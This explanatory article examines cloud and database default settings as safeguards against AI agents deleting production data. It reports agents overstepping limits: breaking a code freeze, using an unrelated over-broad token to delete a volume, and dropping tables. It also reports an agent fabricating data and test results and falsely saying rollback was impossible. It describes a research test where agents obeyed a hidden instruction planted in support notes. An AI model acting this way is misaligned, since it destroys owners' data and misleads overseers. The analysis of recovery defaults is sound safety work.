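# Cloud and database providers' default settings as a safety layer for AI agents

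## What provider defaults are and how AI agents meet them

A cloud or database provider is a company that rents out servers, storage and databases over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest; Railway, Neon and Supabase are smaller firms that serve mainly software developers. A rented database comes with dozens of settings that the provider has already chosen, such as how many days of backups to keep, whether a delete command takes effect at once, and which actions an access key permits. These settings are called defaults, and they apply unless the customer changes them.

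These settings used to affect only people and their scripts. They now also affect AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software, with little or no step-by-step approval. An agent repairing a failed deployment may create a server, change a configuration and delete a storage volume. Unlike an intruder, it has valid access. If it deletes the wrong volume, the customer's loss depends partly on the agent's mistake and partly on how the provider handles delete commands.

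### The path of a request

The management API is the provider's programming interface for creating, changing and deleting whole resources, such as a database server or a storage volume (a virtual disk). To delete a volume, an agent sends the API a message that names the operation and the volume and includes a token, a secret string that proves the caller is authorised. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab printed the message that deleted PocketOS's production data in April 2026. Its three lines contain a web address, a token, and the operation `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier.

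When an API receives such a message, it typically checks that the token is valid and that its scope, the set of actions and resources it allows, covers the request. It may also check whether the resource has a setting that forbids deletion. If the request passes these checks, the provider destroys the volume or marks it for destruction later. Railway's API handled the agent's call as it would have handled one from a deployment script. The provider's choices affect each of these steps, including how much access a token gives. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway offered narrower tokens, but says "the path of least resistance" produced one with more access than the work required.

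An agent drops a table through a database connection, the channel that carries statements to the data inside a database, rather than through the management API. It usually logs in as a database user instead of presenting the provider's token. The database engine, a program such as PostgreSQL or MySQL, checks that user's permissions and runs the statement. A management API setting that forbids deletion of the database server therefore does not stop an agent from emptying every table on it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, also distinguish damage through deployment tools or a volume API from damage through statements to the engine. Engines have their own defaults, some of which keep a copy of a table before dropping it.

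Providers can limit the harm in several ways. Deletion protection blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. Soft delete hides a resource at once but destroys it only after a set period, during which the customer can restore it. A snapshot is a full copy of a database or disk at one moment. Point-in-time recovery uses a stored record of changes to rebuild a database as it stood at any chosen moment. The retention window is how far back the provider keeps the copies or the record. A provider may also keep provider-held backups for its own purposes, which customers cannot see and are not promised. Railway, for example, keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

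Other measures take effect before an agent makes a mistake. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to software, and an MCP server offers an agent a fixed list of tools for a product instead of its full API. A branch is a cheap, separate copy of a database that an agent can change without affecting the original.

### Default, option, recommendation, rule

Any of these measures can reach the customer in four ways, and Amazon RDS, AWS's service for renting relational databases, has an example of each. According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, RDS keeps automated backups by default for seven days if the database was created in the web console, and for one day if it was created through the API or the command line. The customer can choose any period up to 35 days, or zero, which turns automated backups off. For clusters that span several data-centre zones, however,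 the minimum is one day, a compulsory rule that prevents anyone from turning automated backups off.

When a customer restores an RDS database through the API, deletion protection stays off unless the caller turns it on, according to AWS's *deletionProtection*. AWS also recommends that customers take a manual snapshot before deleting a database, because this makes the deletion faster. Such a recommendation, like the settings that Supabase recommends for customers who connect agents, has no effect on customers who don't read it.

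Options, defaults and rules protect different customers. An option protects those who knew about it and turned it on. A default protects everyone who did nothing, until someone changes it, and an agent with a broad enough token can do that. A rule can't be switched off, so it also protects customers who would have switched it off by mistake, but it also overrules those who had good reason to.

Providers use the word "default" more loosely, as two announcements from 2026 show. One, AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026), published in August, describes a setting that keeps new AI features in Amazon Quick, a workplace AI and data-analysis product, away from users until an administrator approves them. An administrator has to switch the setting on in a permissions profile, and it applies only to users with that profile. AWS's technical documentation, *Deny by Default*,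 states in its entry for the relevant field: "When omitted, the default behavior is allow by default." The feature's name comes from access control, where "deny by default" describes how a policy treats anything it does not list, not what a customer gets by doing nothing.

According to the same documentation, updating a profile from the command line replaces the whole profile, so an update that leaves the field out removes the restriction. A script or an agent updating the profile to allow one more feature could accidentally allow all of them.

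*Raising the security baseline* (Cuevas and Patankar, 2026) announced in April that the free tier of Security Command Center, Google Cloud's tool for finding security problems in a customer's account, was now on automatically for eligible customers. The tier includes more than 44 checks for risky configurations, a dashboard for AI risks and a scanner for software vulnerabilities. This is a true default, because the service runs without any action by the customer. However, automatic activation excludes organisations that already pay for a higher tier and those that restrict where their data may be stored, according to Google Cloud's documentation, and newly enrolled organisations still have to enable the vulnerability scanner by hand. The listed features detect and report problems, but none of them refuses or delays a command to delete a database, so this default offers little protection against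 an agent's mistakes.

### Safeguards for people, commands for programs

The RDS console and API had different backup defaults, and they also have different steps for deleting a database. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, a person using the console has to type "delete me" before the delete button works. On the command line, deletion takes a single command, with flags for the final snapshot and the automated backups, and AWS lists no confirmation step.

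| Amazon RDS, where the customer has chosen nothing | Web console | API or command line |
|---|---|---|
| Retention window for a new database | Seven days | One day |
| Deletion protection | On for a new database | Off for a database restored through the API |
| Last step before deletion | Typing "delete me" | None beyond the command |

*Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (AWS, 2018) announced a setting that was on by default only for databases that customers created in the console under the "production" label. When on, it blocked deletion through the console, the command line and the API, so it offered stronger protection than a typed confirmation, which exists only on the web page. A caller whose token also permits changes to the database can turn protection off with one more command and then delete the database, though the initial refusal at least forces a second, deliberate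 step.

Providers put confirmation steps on the web page because a person at a dashboard can click the wrong button, and a warning or a typed name gives them a moment to notice. A script runs unattended, so a request for confirmation would halt it, and whoever wrote it had presumably thought about the deletion and tested it. Abdelwahab describes the resulting contract at Railway as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation, in this kind of API, is any call that changes something). Automated deployment systems had relied on that for years. Railway's dashboard therefore gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, while its API destroyed the volume at once. Railway removed this difference after the April incident.

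An agent sends commands through the same channel as a script, but it composes them on the spot from its own reading of a task, and nobody has tested them. The typed confirmation would do little to stop an agent even if the agent encountered it, because a model that has decided to delete a database can easily type "delete me". The confirmation slows people down by interrupting them. A delay before the data is erased works whether a person, a script or an agent gave the command.

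Agents tend to work through the API and MCP rather than the dashboard, according to Abdelwahab, who gives no figures. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues show why in an early experiment, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). They built prototype agents for four ways of managing servers on Azure: a programming library, the command line, infrastructure code (files that describe the desired set-up, which a tool such as Terraform turns into API calls) and the web portal. All four use the same underlying API. Each agent had eight attempts at each of three tasks that involved creating virtual machines. The command-line agent succeeded every time and needed 1.6 steps on average. The web agent succeeded in a third of its attempts and needed 46 steps, because each click changed the page and the agent had to look at it again.

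The web agent matched the command-line agent's success rate at changing existing machines, though it took 20 steps instead of three, and it did best of all at looking up their status. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the exact ratios are out of date. But one command has an advantage over dozens of clicks whatever the model, which gives agents a reason to use the API for creating and deleting resources.

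When an agent creates an RDS database from the command line, the database keeps one day of backups by default, compared with seven days if a person creates it in the console.

### Whether customers keep what they get

Defaults matter because customers don't routinely review them. The best before-and-after figures come from multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft reported in November 2023, from internal data, that 0.7% of monthly users of its identity service for businesses had multi-factor login in 2017. Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018, and the share rose to 1.8% over the following year. In 2019 the company turned it on by default for new customer organisations. More than 80% of them left it on, and total use passed 25%, though changes in working life during the pandemic contributed. From 2022 Microsoft extended the default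 to existing customers, more than 94% of whom kept it, and by late 2023 total use was just over 37%.

Removing the price raised adoption by about one percentage point, while changing the default, with some help from the pandemic, raised it by more than twenty. The 94% figure is probably higher than it would be among all customers, however, because Microsoft began the 2022 extension with organisations that had no custom access policies and were not actively using older login software that the change might break. Their administrators could accept, postpone for up to 14 days or opt out. Customers who have never changed a setting are the most likely to keep a default, but they are also the ones for whom a deletion default would matter most. Microsoft also reported 80% fewer compromised accounts among organisations with the defaults on, but this is weaker evidence of cause because the organisations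 chose whether to keep them on.

For consumer accounts, Microsoft had gone straight to requiring a second factor. From 2013 it blocked sign-ins to any account older than 60 days that lacked one, and coverage of those accounts reached 100%. It has since moved closer to a requirement for businesses. The 2023 announcement introduced login policies that take effect after 90 days unless an administrator disables them.

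Results are more mixed for storage buckets, which hold cloud customers' files. AWS began to block public access to new buckets by default in April 2023, and Azure did the same for new storage accounts that November. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which draws on data from thousands of customers of the monitoring and security company Datadog, found that the share of AWS buckets under a block rose from 73% to 79% in a year. On Azure, the share of containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6%. Yet the share of AWS buckets that were public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. A plausible explanation is that the new default mostly covered buckets that nobody would have opened anyway, while the open ones were older or open on purpose. By 2025 the share of AWS buckets under a block had levelled off. Tafani-Dereeper, in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, points out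 that the AWS default does not cover buckets created before April 2023. New defaults like this one leave older resources unprotected, and these often include a company's most valuable database.

One of Datadog's findings suggests that people don't keep defaults only because the defaults suit them. AWS servers get temporary credentials from an internal service, and the second version of that service blocks a common way of stealing them. In 2024, only 32% of servers enforced the second version, although 70% had used only that version in the previous two weeks. Many servers could therefore have enforced it without breaking anything, but their owners had not turned enforcement on. AWS had made enforcement the default in one of its popular system images before the newest servers were launched. Enforcement was on for 42% of running servers launched in the two weeks before the survey, compared with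 10% of those more than a year old.

Customers often keep unsafe defaults too. In the same survey, a third of Google Cloud virtual machines had sensitive permissions that came with a default identity, down from 37% a year earlier. Azure automatically creates long-lived access keys with each of its AI resources, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of Azure organisations leave this default unchanged. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, 17% of organisations use the equivalent keys. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a key can exist without anyone using it, but an agent that searches a disk for credentials could still find and use an unused key.

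Customers do sometimes change defaults. Most clusters on AWS's Kubernetes service (a system for running many applications together) had audit logs turned on in 2024, although AWS leaves them off by default. All the figures here concern break-ins or leaks, and none measures whether customers change how long backups are kept or turn on deletion protection, so applying the evidence about login settings to deletion settings is an inference. Because backups add to the bill, customers may look at those settings more closely, or keep backups for less time.

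With that reservation, the numbers justify testing the thesis that provider defaults act as safety controls for AI agents, although providers seldom designed them for that purpose and few people discuss them that way. AWS introduced deletion protection in 2018, years before anyone gave an agent access to a database, but it also blocks an agent's delete command. Kaya and colleagues observe that public argument after an incident mostly concerns what the model should have known or what its wrapper should have blocked, with the database "usually treated as the passive victim". The thesis would fail if agents could switch off such protections as readily as they delete data, or if the size of the loss depended mainly on the model.

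## Four deleted databases and the settings behind them

Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents with valid access deleted or emptied four live databases in cases that became public. Nobody had asked the agents to delete live data, and their work did not require it. Most or all of the data was recovered in each case, always from a different source, but two of the customers waited a day or more for it. Developers call the live system "production" and the copies in which they build and test changes "development" and "staging".

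### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit sells a software development environment in which an AI agent writes an application and works on its database. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days with the agent building a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin asked why, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, adds that the agent produced fake data and invented test results.

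The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit had no mode that enforced it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. The more important problem was the lack of separation between development and production. Masad wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible", as SFist (2025) reported. Within days Replit began to separate the two databases automatically.

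The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that returned an application and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the blogger Jack Vanlightly. Masad called it a "one-click restore", but it is unclear how long it took. Any undo function may go unused if the customer relies on the agent for information about the product.

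The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for what it considered a quickly built pet project, so the loss may have mattered less than the headlines suggested. It also noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards in an Amazon RDS database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, from his newsletter alexeyondata, gives his own timeline. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second project's website to AWS.

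Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, which records every resource it has created in a state file. Terraform compares this file with the configuration to decide what to create or destroy. Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform project as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep them apart. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and planned to build everything again. In the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that he expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. The agent was running without permission checks, so it was already creating them when he stopped it.

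Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. Terraform's state file now described the real course platform. The agent then proposed having Terraform destroy everything listed in that file, which would be simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m., Terraform deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform's infrastructure.

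Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But the automated snapshots had been deleted too. AWS support later explained that the request was to delete everything. Grigorev teaches Terraform, but he had not known that RDS backups could be deleted along with their database. "I don't know who decided that was a good idea," he told Rootly. AWS would have refused the request if deletion protection had been on, but he turned it on only afterwards.

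The RDS event log still listed that morning's backup, but the link to it did not work. Around midnight Grigorev bought a higher support plan because his existing one did not let him report a technical fault. An engineer answered in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's console. AWS restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Until then he had been preparing to lose the older courses permanently. He could not restore the snapshot himself, so his recovery depended on AWS having kept it and on someone there looking for it.

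### PocketOS on Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was on a routine task in staging when it found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

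The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to his whole account. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held production data. Railway's API, which then had no delay on deletions, destroyed the volume in a single call, and the episode took nine seconds.

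The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored its data from it, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no bookings for. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from his database, but Stripe, the payment company, continued to bill them.

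When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. He reached Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, on Sunday. Both men later said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The data came back "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. PocketOS had been without it for about two days, nearly all of which passed before Crane reached Cooper.

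Crane and Railway disagree about where the backups were. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so one deletion destroyed both, and he quoted a line from Railway's documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Information Age reported that he had been unaware of that line. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the deletion had spread through Railway's records and made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also kept offsite disaster backups.

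The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Abdelwahab does not say where customer-configured backups are stored. Railway has since added a delay to the deletion of backups as well as volumes, which suggests that deleting a volume used to start the deletion of its backups. But Crane was wrong to conclude that a three-month-old copy was the best one left. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specified which copy Railway restored from. If it was an offsite copy, Crane could be right about the ordinary backups even though Railway recovered the data.

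They also disagree about the token: Crane claimed that every Railway token had full powers, contrary to Abdelwahab's account of narrower ones.

Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, soon asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, after a command had removed all the tables in their business database. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes. This volume was intact, and the command was a valid statement inside the database, so without backups set up by the customer, there was nothing to roll back to. The customer answered that Railway's post on PocketOS had given the impression of wider protection.

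### A Supabase database, July 2026

The fourth agent also did its damage through a database connection. A developer had given Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, direct access to the production database of a personal website hosted on Supabase. The agent was reworking the site's comparison pages and had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the damage to 28 July 2026.

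The site used Prisma, a toolkit for describing a database's structure in code and changing it through scripts called migrations. To work out the structure that a set of migrations produces, older versions of Prisma run them in a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma first empties without a confirmation prompt. Prisma usually creates this database itself. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that many hosting companies don't allow this, so the developer has to supply an address. The agent supplied the address of the production database. Prisma's documentation warns against doing so, but Prisma ran the command, and the agent's login had permission to drop every table.

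Prisma cleared the database and began rebuilding its structure from an outdated set of migrations. According to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the reset affected all 22 tables and removed almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them. Unlike Replit's agent, this one stopped and immediately told the developer what it had done.

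The published accounts don't state what percentage of the data was recovered, how long recovery took, or whose backups were used. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. "Recovered or rebuilt" combines two different outcomes, because a developer can retype a tool's description but can't recreate a user's review without a copy. Antipov writes that backups saved only part of the data, some survived in other places, and the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

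### Why these cases became public

These are publicised cases, so they can't show how often agents delete databases or how often the data is recovered. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a case that got much less attention. A user of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity, a coding tool, found that the agent had deleted everything in a Supabase database. The app had only a few clients, and the user was having to recover the information by hand. Cases in which deletion protection blocks an agent's delete command are even less likely to make the news. There is also no reliable count of how often agents could have done such damage, but the number must be large, because agents now create 60% of new databases at Supabase, according to Knight (2026) in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*.

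Publicity may also have helped. Crane got his data back after a post that millions of people saw, whereas the owner of the emptied Railway database had only a support thread.

Incident catalogues that draw on press reports can instead overstate the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) is dated 7 March, a week after AWS restored Grigorev's data, but describes the data as lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. It also states that the outage lasted 30 hours, which was only how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post.

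### The dispute over blame

The most obvious cause is the model. At Replit the agent broke an explicit instruction, and at PocketOS it came up with a destructive fix for a small problem. Crane had used what he called the best model on the market and had written safety rules into his project, so he had already done much of what vendors recommend. The problem isn't limited to one company's model, since the AI Incident Database also lists a report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted an engineer's production database during local testing.

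Crane emphasized his agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. Such a text is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes it afterwards in answer to a question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. Blaming the model also doesn't fit the DataTalks.Club case well, because Claude had advised against combining the two projects, and Grigorev saw the final command coming and let it run.

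Grigorev wrote in his newsletter, "This incident was my fault", explaining that he had delegated decisions he should have reviewed and relied on backups he had never fully tested. Many readers likewise blamed Crane. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its headline from the verdict that it was "entirely this guy's fault". The Stack was similarly hard on Lemkin, who had apparently not read the manual.

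This view explains how the agents got so much access. Each operator had let an agent work where it could reach production, and Grigorev and the Supabase developer had done so knowingly. It also points to things customers can change today. Grigorev, for example, has stopped letting agents run Terraform commands for him. But it assumes that operators knew what they were risking. Grigorev did not know that deleting the database would also delete his backups, and Crane did not know that a token made for web domains could delete a volume. If somebody who teaches Terraform can be surprised by what a deletion removes, less experienced customers will be too. Grigorev listed among his lessons that the database had been "too easy to delete".

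Madden, who writes for Prisma, calls such losses "tool failures" rather than agent failures, and argues that database tools have for decades left it to users to know which commands are dangerous. His argument fits the Supabase case well, because a command for planning a change should not be able to erase a live database, and a tired person could have pasted the same wrong address. Prisma has an interest in this diagnosis, since the post promotes a new version that has no shadow database. The argument also applies less well to PocketOS, where the agent bypassed Railway's own tools and sent a request straight to the API. Madden accepts that no tool can stop an agent that holds the production login from connecting directly.

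The provider may also be responsible. Cooper mainly blamed the customer and the model, describing the PocketOS deletion as the work of a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, but he acknowledged in the same statement that the API call lacked the delay Railway used elsewhere. Crane thought Railway's failings were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with production data on the platform. Philip Miller of Progress Software, a software company, told TechRound that the deletion was "an architecture decision" and not an AI failure. That leaves open whose decision it was. Crane kept the token on disk, but Railway had designed what the token could do and how quickly a deletion took effect.

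Provider settings help explain how recovery went after each deletion, but they can't explain why an agent tried to delete anything. AWS and Railway carried out authenticated requests, and neither could tell from the request alone that the customer would regret it. Lemkin could run a rollback himself, while Grigorev and Crane had to wait for staff to find copies they could not see. People arguing about these incidents often treat the cause of a deletion and the size of the loss as one question, although different parties may control them.

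Replit and Railway both changed their systems within days, without waiting for a better model. If Railway's new delay had been in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon. It would not have helped the Supabase developer, whose agent never sent the provider a deletion request.

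## Evidence on whether defaults decide the damage

The argument for treating provider defaults as safety controls has three premises:

1. Agents sometimes destroy data that their users wanted to keep, even when their instructions should have prevented it.
2. Some of these mistakes reach live systems whose owners have kept the default settings.
3. Default settings differ in what a mistake destroys and in what the owner can undo afterwards.

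If all of this is true, defaults partly determine how much damage an agent's mistake does. Case reports can show that agents make such mistakes. We would need a survey to learn how many live systems run on defaults, and nobody seems to have done one. Showing that the settings change the outcome requires an experiment that repeats the same mistakes under different settings. Kaya and colleagues ran one in October 2026.

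### Agents make destructive mistakes

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, either because it ignored the instruction or because the software around the model had cut it out when shortening a long session to fit the model's memory. Many other reports describe errors that no instruction had anticipated. In one, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol stands for on the command line.

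*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider field, with 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Most describe attacks, security flaws or research demonstrations. Of the 92 events with no attacker, 87 caused real harm, though some involved physical machines rather than software.

Like the four publicised database deletions, these collections can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues show that their figures depend on who publishes. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when they exclude the ten sources with the most records. Zhong and colleagues excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often people request deletions they later regret.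 Both teams also have an interest in the problem, since Zhong and colleagues built a file system meant to solve it and Kumar's employer sells security products for agents.

Controlled tests measure how often agents take harmful actions, but only on the tasks that the testers wrote. SABER, a benchmark that Kaya and colleagues cite, found harmful actions in more than 54% of cases for every model tested. In Kaya and colleagues' own experiment, agents under a code freeze had to count cancelled orders without changing anything, and none wrote to the database in 612 trials. But counting orders gives an agent no reason to change data, whereas Replit's agent was building an application when it broke its freeze.

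Agents in the same experiment did much more damage by following an instruction too literally. One task was to tidy up a production database by removing everything except five named tables. The list left out a backup copy of the orders table, and the agent deleted it in about 80% of trials on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite. A cautious database administrator would probably have asked first. The premise that agents err despite their instructions is therefore sound but too narrow, since many losses come from incomplete instructions.

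### How mistakes reach live systems

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes two near misses at an anonymised team. Three developers had turned off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down, and their working environments contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two agents ran `DROP TABLE` in production. Both times, the table was a temporary one the developer had just created, so nobody lost anything, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped the same command against an important table. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for Bluebear Security, a security company, and say the case does not show how common such set-ups are. It is useful mainly because harmless events like this rarely become public.

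The default settings of agent tools don't reliably keep agents away from live systems. Zhong and colleagues compared six popular coding tools and found that only Codex CLI and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default. The sandbox restricts which files an agent's commands can reach, but both tools could offer to rerun a blocked command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered a sandbox as an option, and OpenCode had none. Even a working file sandbox doesn't stop an agent with network access and a token from calling a provider's management API.

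In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products. They described products that are open by default, such as Aider, a coding tool without a sandbox, as "frictionless but incident-prone". They called products that are closed by default "safe but obstructive", such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs in a container without network access. They based these judgements on documentation and known incidents and did not compare incident rates. An open tool might have more incidents partly because people use it for more ambitious work.

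Nobody has counted how many of the databases that agents can reach have deletion protection turned off or only the standard backups. Many probably do, as Grigorev's did, since there is evidence that customers keep default login and storage settings. This premise is the least tested of the three, but it requires only that some live systems use the defaults.

### What reports leave out about recovery

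The incident collections contain less information about recovery. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial). Another 31% were easy to reverse, for example with a version control system, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup.

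Similar mistakes can therefore end very differently, but the 40% does not estimate how often an agent's deletion is permanent, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it. Some of the unrecoverable cases are leaked passwords, which no backup can undo. Most of the reports also concern files on developers' own computers rather than rented databases. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record whether each event was reversible, but too few of their sources included this information to analyse. Neither team systematically recorded which recovery settings were on, so neither collection can show whether a different default would have changed the outcome.

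### An experiment with the same mistakes on different databases

Kaya and colleagues built a fictional shop in several database engines, with separate production and staging data. They marked every fiftieth production record as protected. After each mistake, they ran a recovery drill in which they tried to restore the data using only the engine's own tools. They counted a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after the drill. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules before running the experiment.

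In the first part, the researchers used scripts rather than AI to make 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting every row, or running a staging clean-up against production. They ran the scripts on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite under several kinds of access. One was the engine's default login, usually an administrator's. Another was a "least-privilege" login, which has only the permissions an ordinary application needs. Others used the administrator's login behind a filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands. They tested each combination with no preparation for recovery and with the minimum backup described in the engine's documentation.

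The second part used live agents in 9,468 trials on nine engines, including a search engine (OpenSearch), an in-memory store (Valkey) and a message-streaming system (Kafka). Each agent had up to 15 turns to run statements, list the contents of the database and write a final report. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt did not mention. In one, the agent learned that the disk was 95% full and had to free up space. None of these trials had a prepared backup, so the only means of recovery were the undo functions that the engine has on by default. The main results come from four models, with 432 trials for each engine and type of login.

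| Share of trials with permanent loss | Protected records, out of the box | Protected records, least privilege | Original records only, out of the box | Original records only, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
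| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | no user accounts | 6.2% | no user accounts |

Cassandra's zero comes from recovery rather than better behavior by agents, which destroyed protected data in 14.4% of trials there, slightly more than on PostgreSQL. Cassandra takes a snapshot by default before it empties or drops a table, and the drill restored the data every time. On ClickHouse, the drill cut the loss from 15.7% of trials to 3.9%, mostly because ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. These before-and-after comparisons are the most direct evidence that a default can decide how much damage remains, because the model, task and engine are the same and only the recovery step differs.

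This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers added the drill for these two engines after they had seen the first results, and they ran it seconds after the mistake. A real customer has to notice the loss first, and eight minutes may not help one who learns of a missing table from a user's complaint. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting.

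The scripted part was much less favourable to the thesis. Kaya and colleagues had predicted that at least 30% of the mistakes would lead to different permanent losses on the four engines, but only one of the 21 comparable mistakes did. PostgreSQL and SQLite can undo a table drop while the transaction, a group of statements that takes effect together, is still open, but MySQL and MariaDB can't. None of the four had any way to undo a completed mistake turned on by default, so a customer gains almost nothing by choosing between them for their default safety settings.

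### How much of the loss was real

In more than half of the agent trials with permanent loss under the out-of-the-box login (215 of 392), the agent destroyed only the backup copy of the orders table and the original orders survived. That is less serious than losing the business's only records, though it matters if the customer needs the backup later. If only losses of original records count, the range of loss rates across engines narrows from 0–15.5% to 0–11.1%, and Valkey has the highest rate instead of SQLite.

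Valkey's figure depends a lot on how the researchers arranged the data. They put production in database 0, where every Valkey connection starts by default. In 23 of the 57 trials with losses, the agent meant to clear staging but ran the command without switching databases first, and so emptied production. With staging in database 0, the same mistake would have been harmless. These losses required both Valkey's default and a layout chosen by whoever set up the database.

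MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, which can help to rebuild lost data. The researchers loaded the shop's data with this log turned off and cleared the log before every trial, so an administrator might have recovered more on a real server whose log covered the database's full history.

Some of the loss also came from a simulated attack rather than a mistake. One task asked the agent to summarise support notes, and the researchers had hidden in one of them an instruction to delete cancelled orders. Agents on the relational engines and ClickHouse often obeyed it once they had read it. Without this attack, original records were lost with default settings in between 2% and 3% of trials on PostgreSQL and in about 5% on MySQL.

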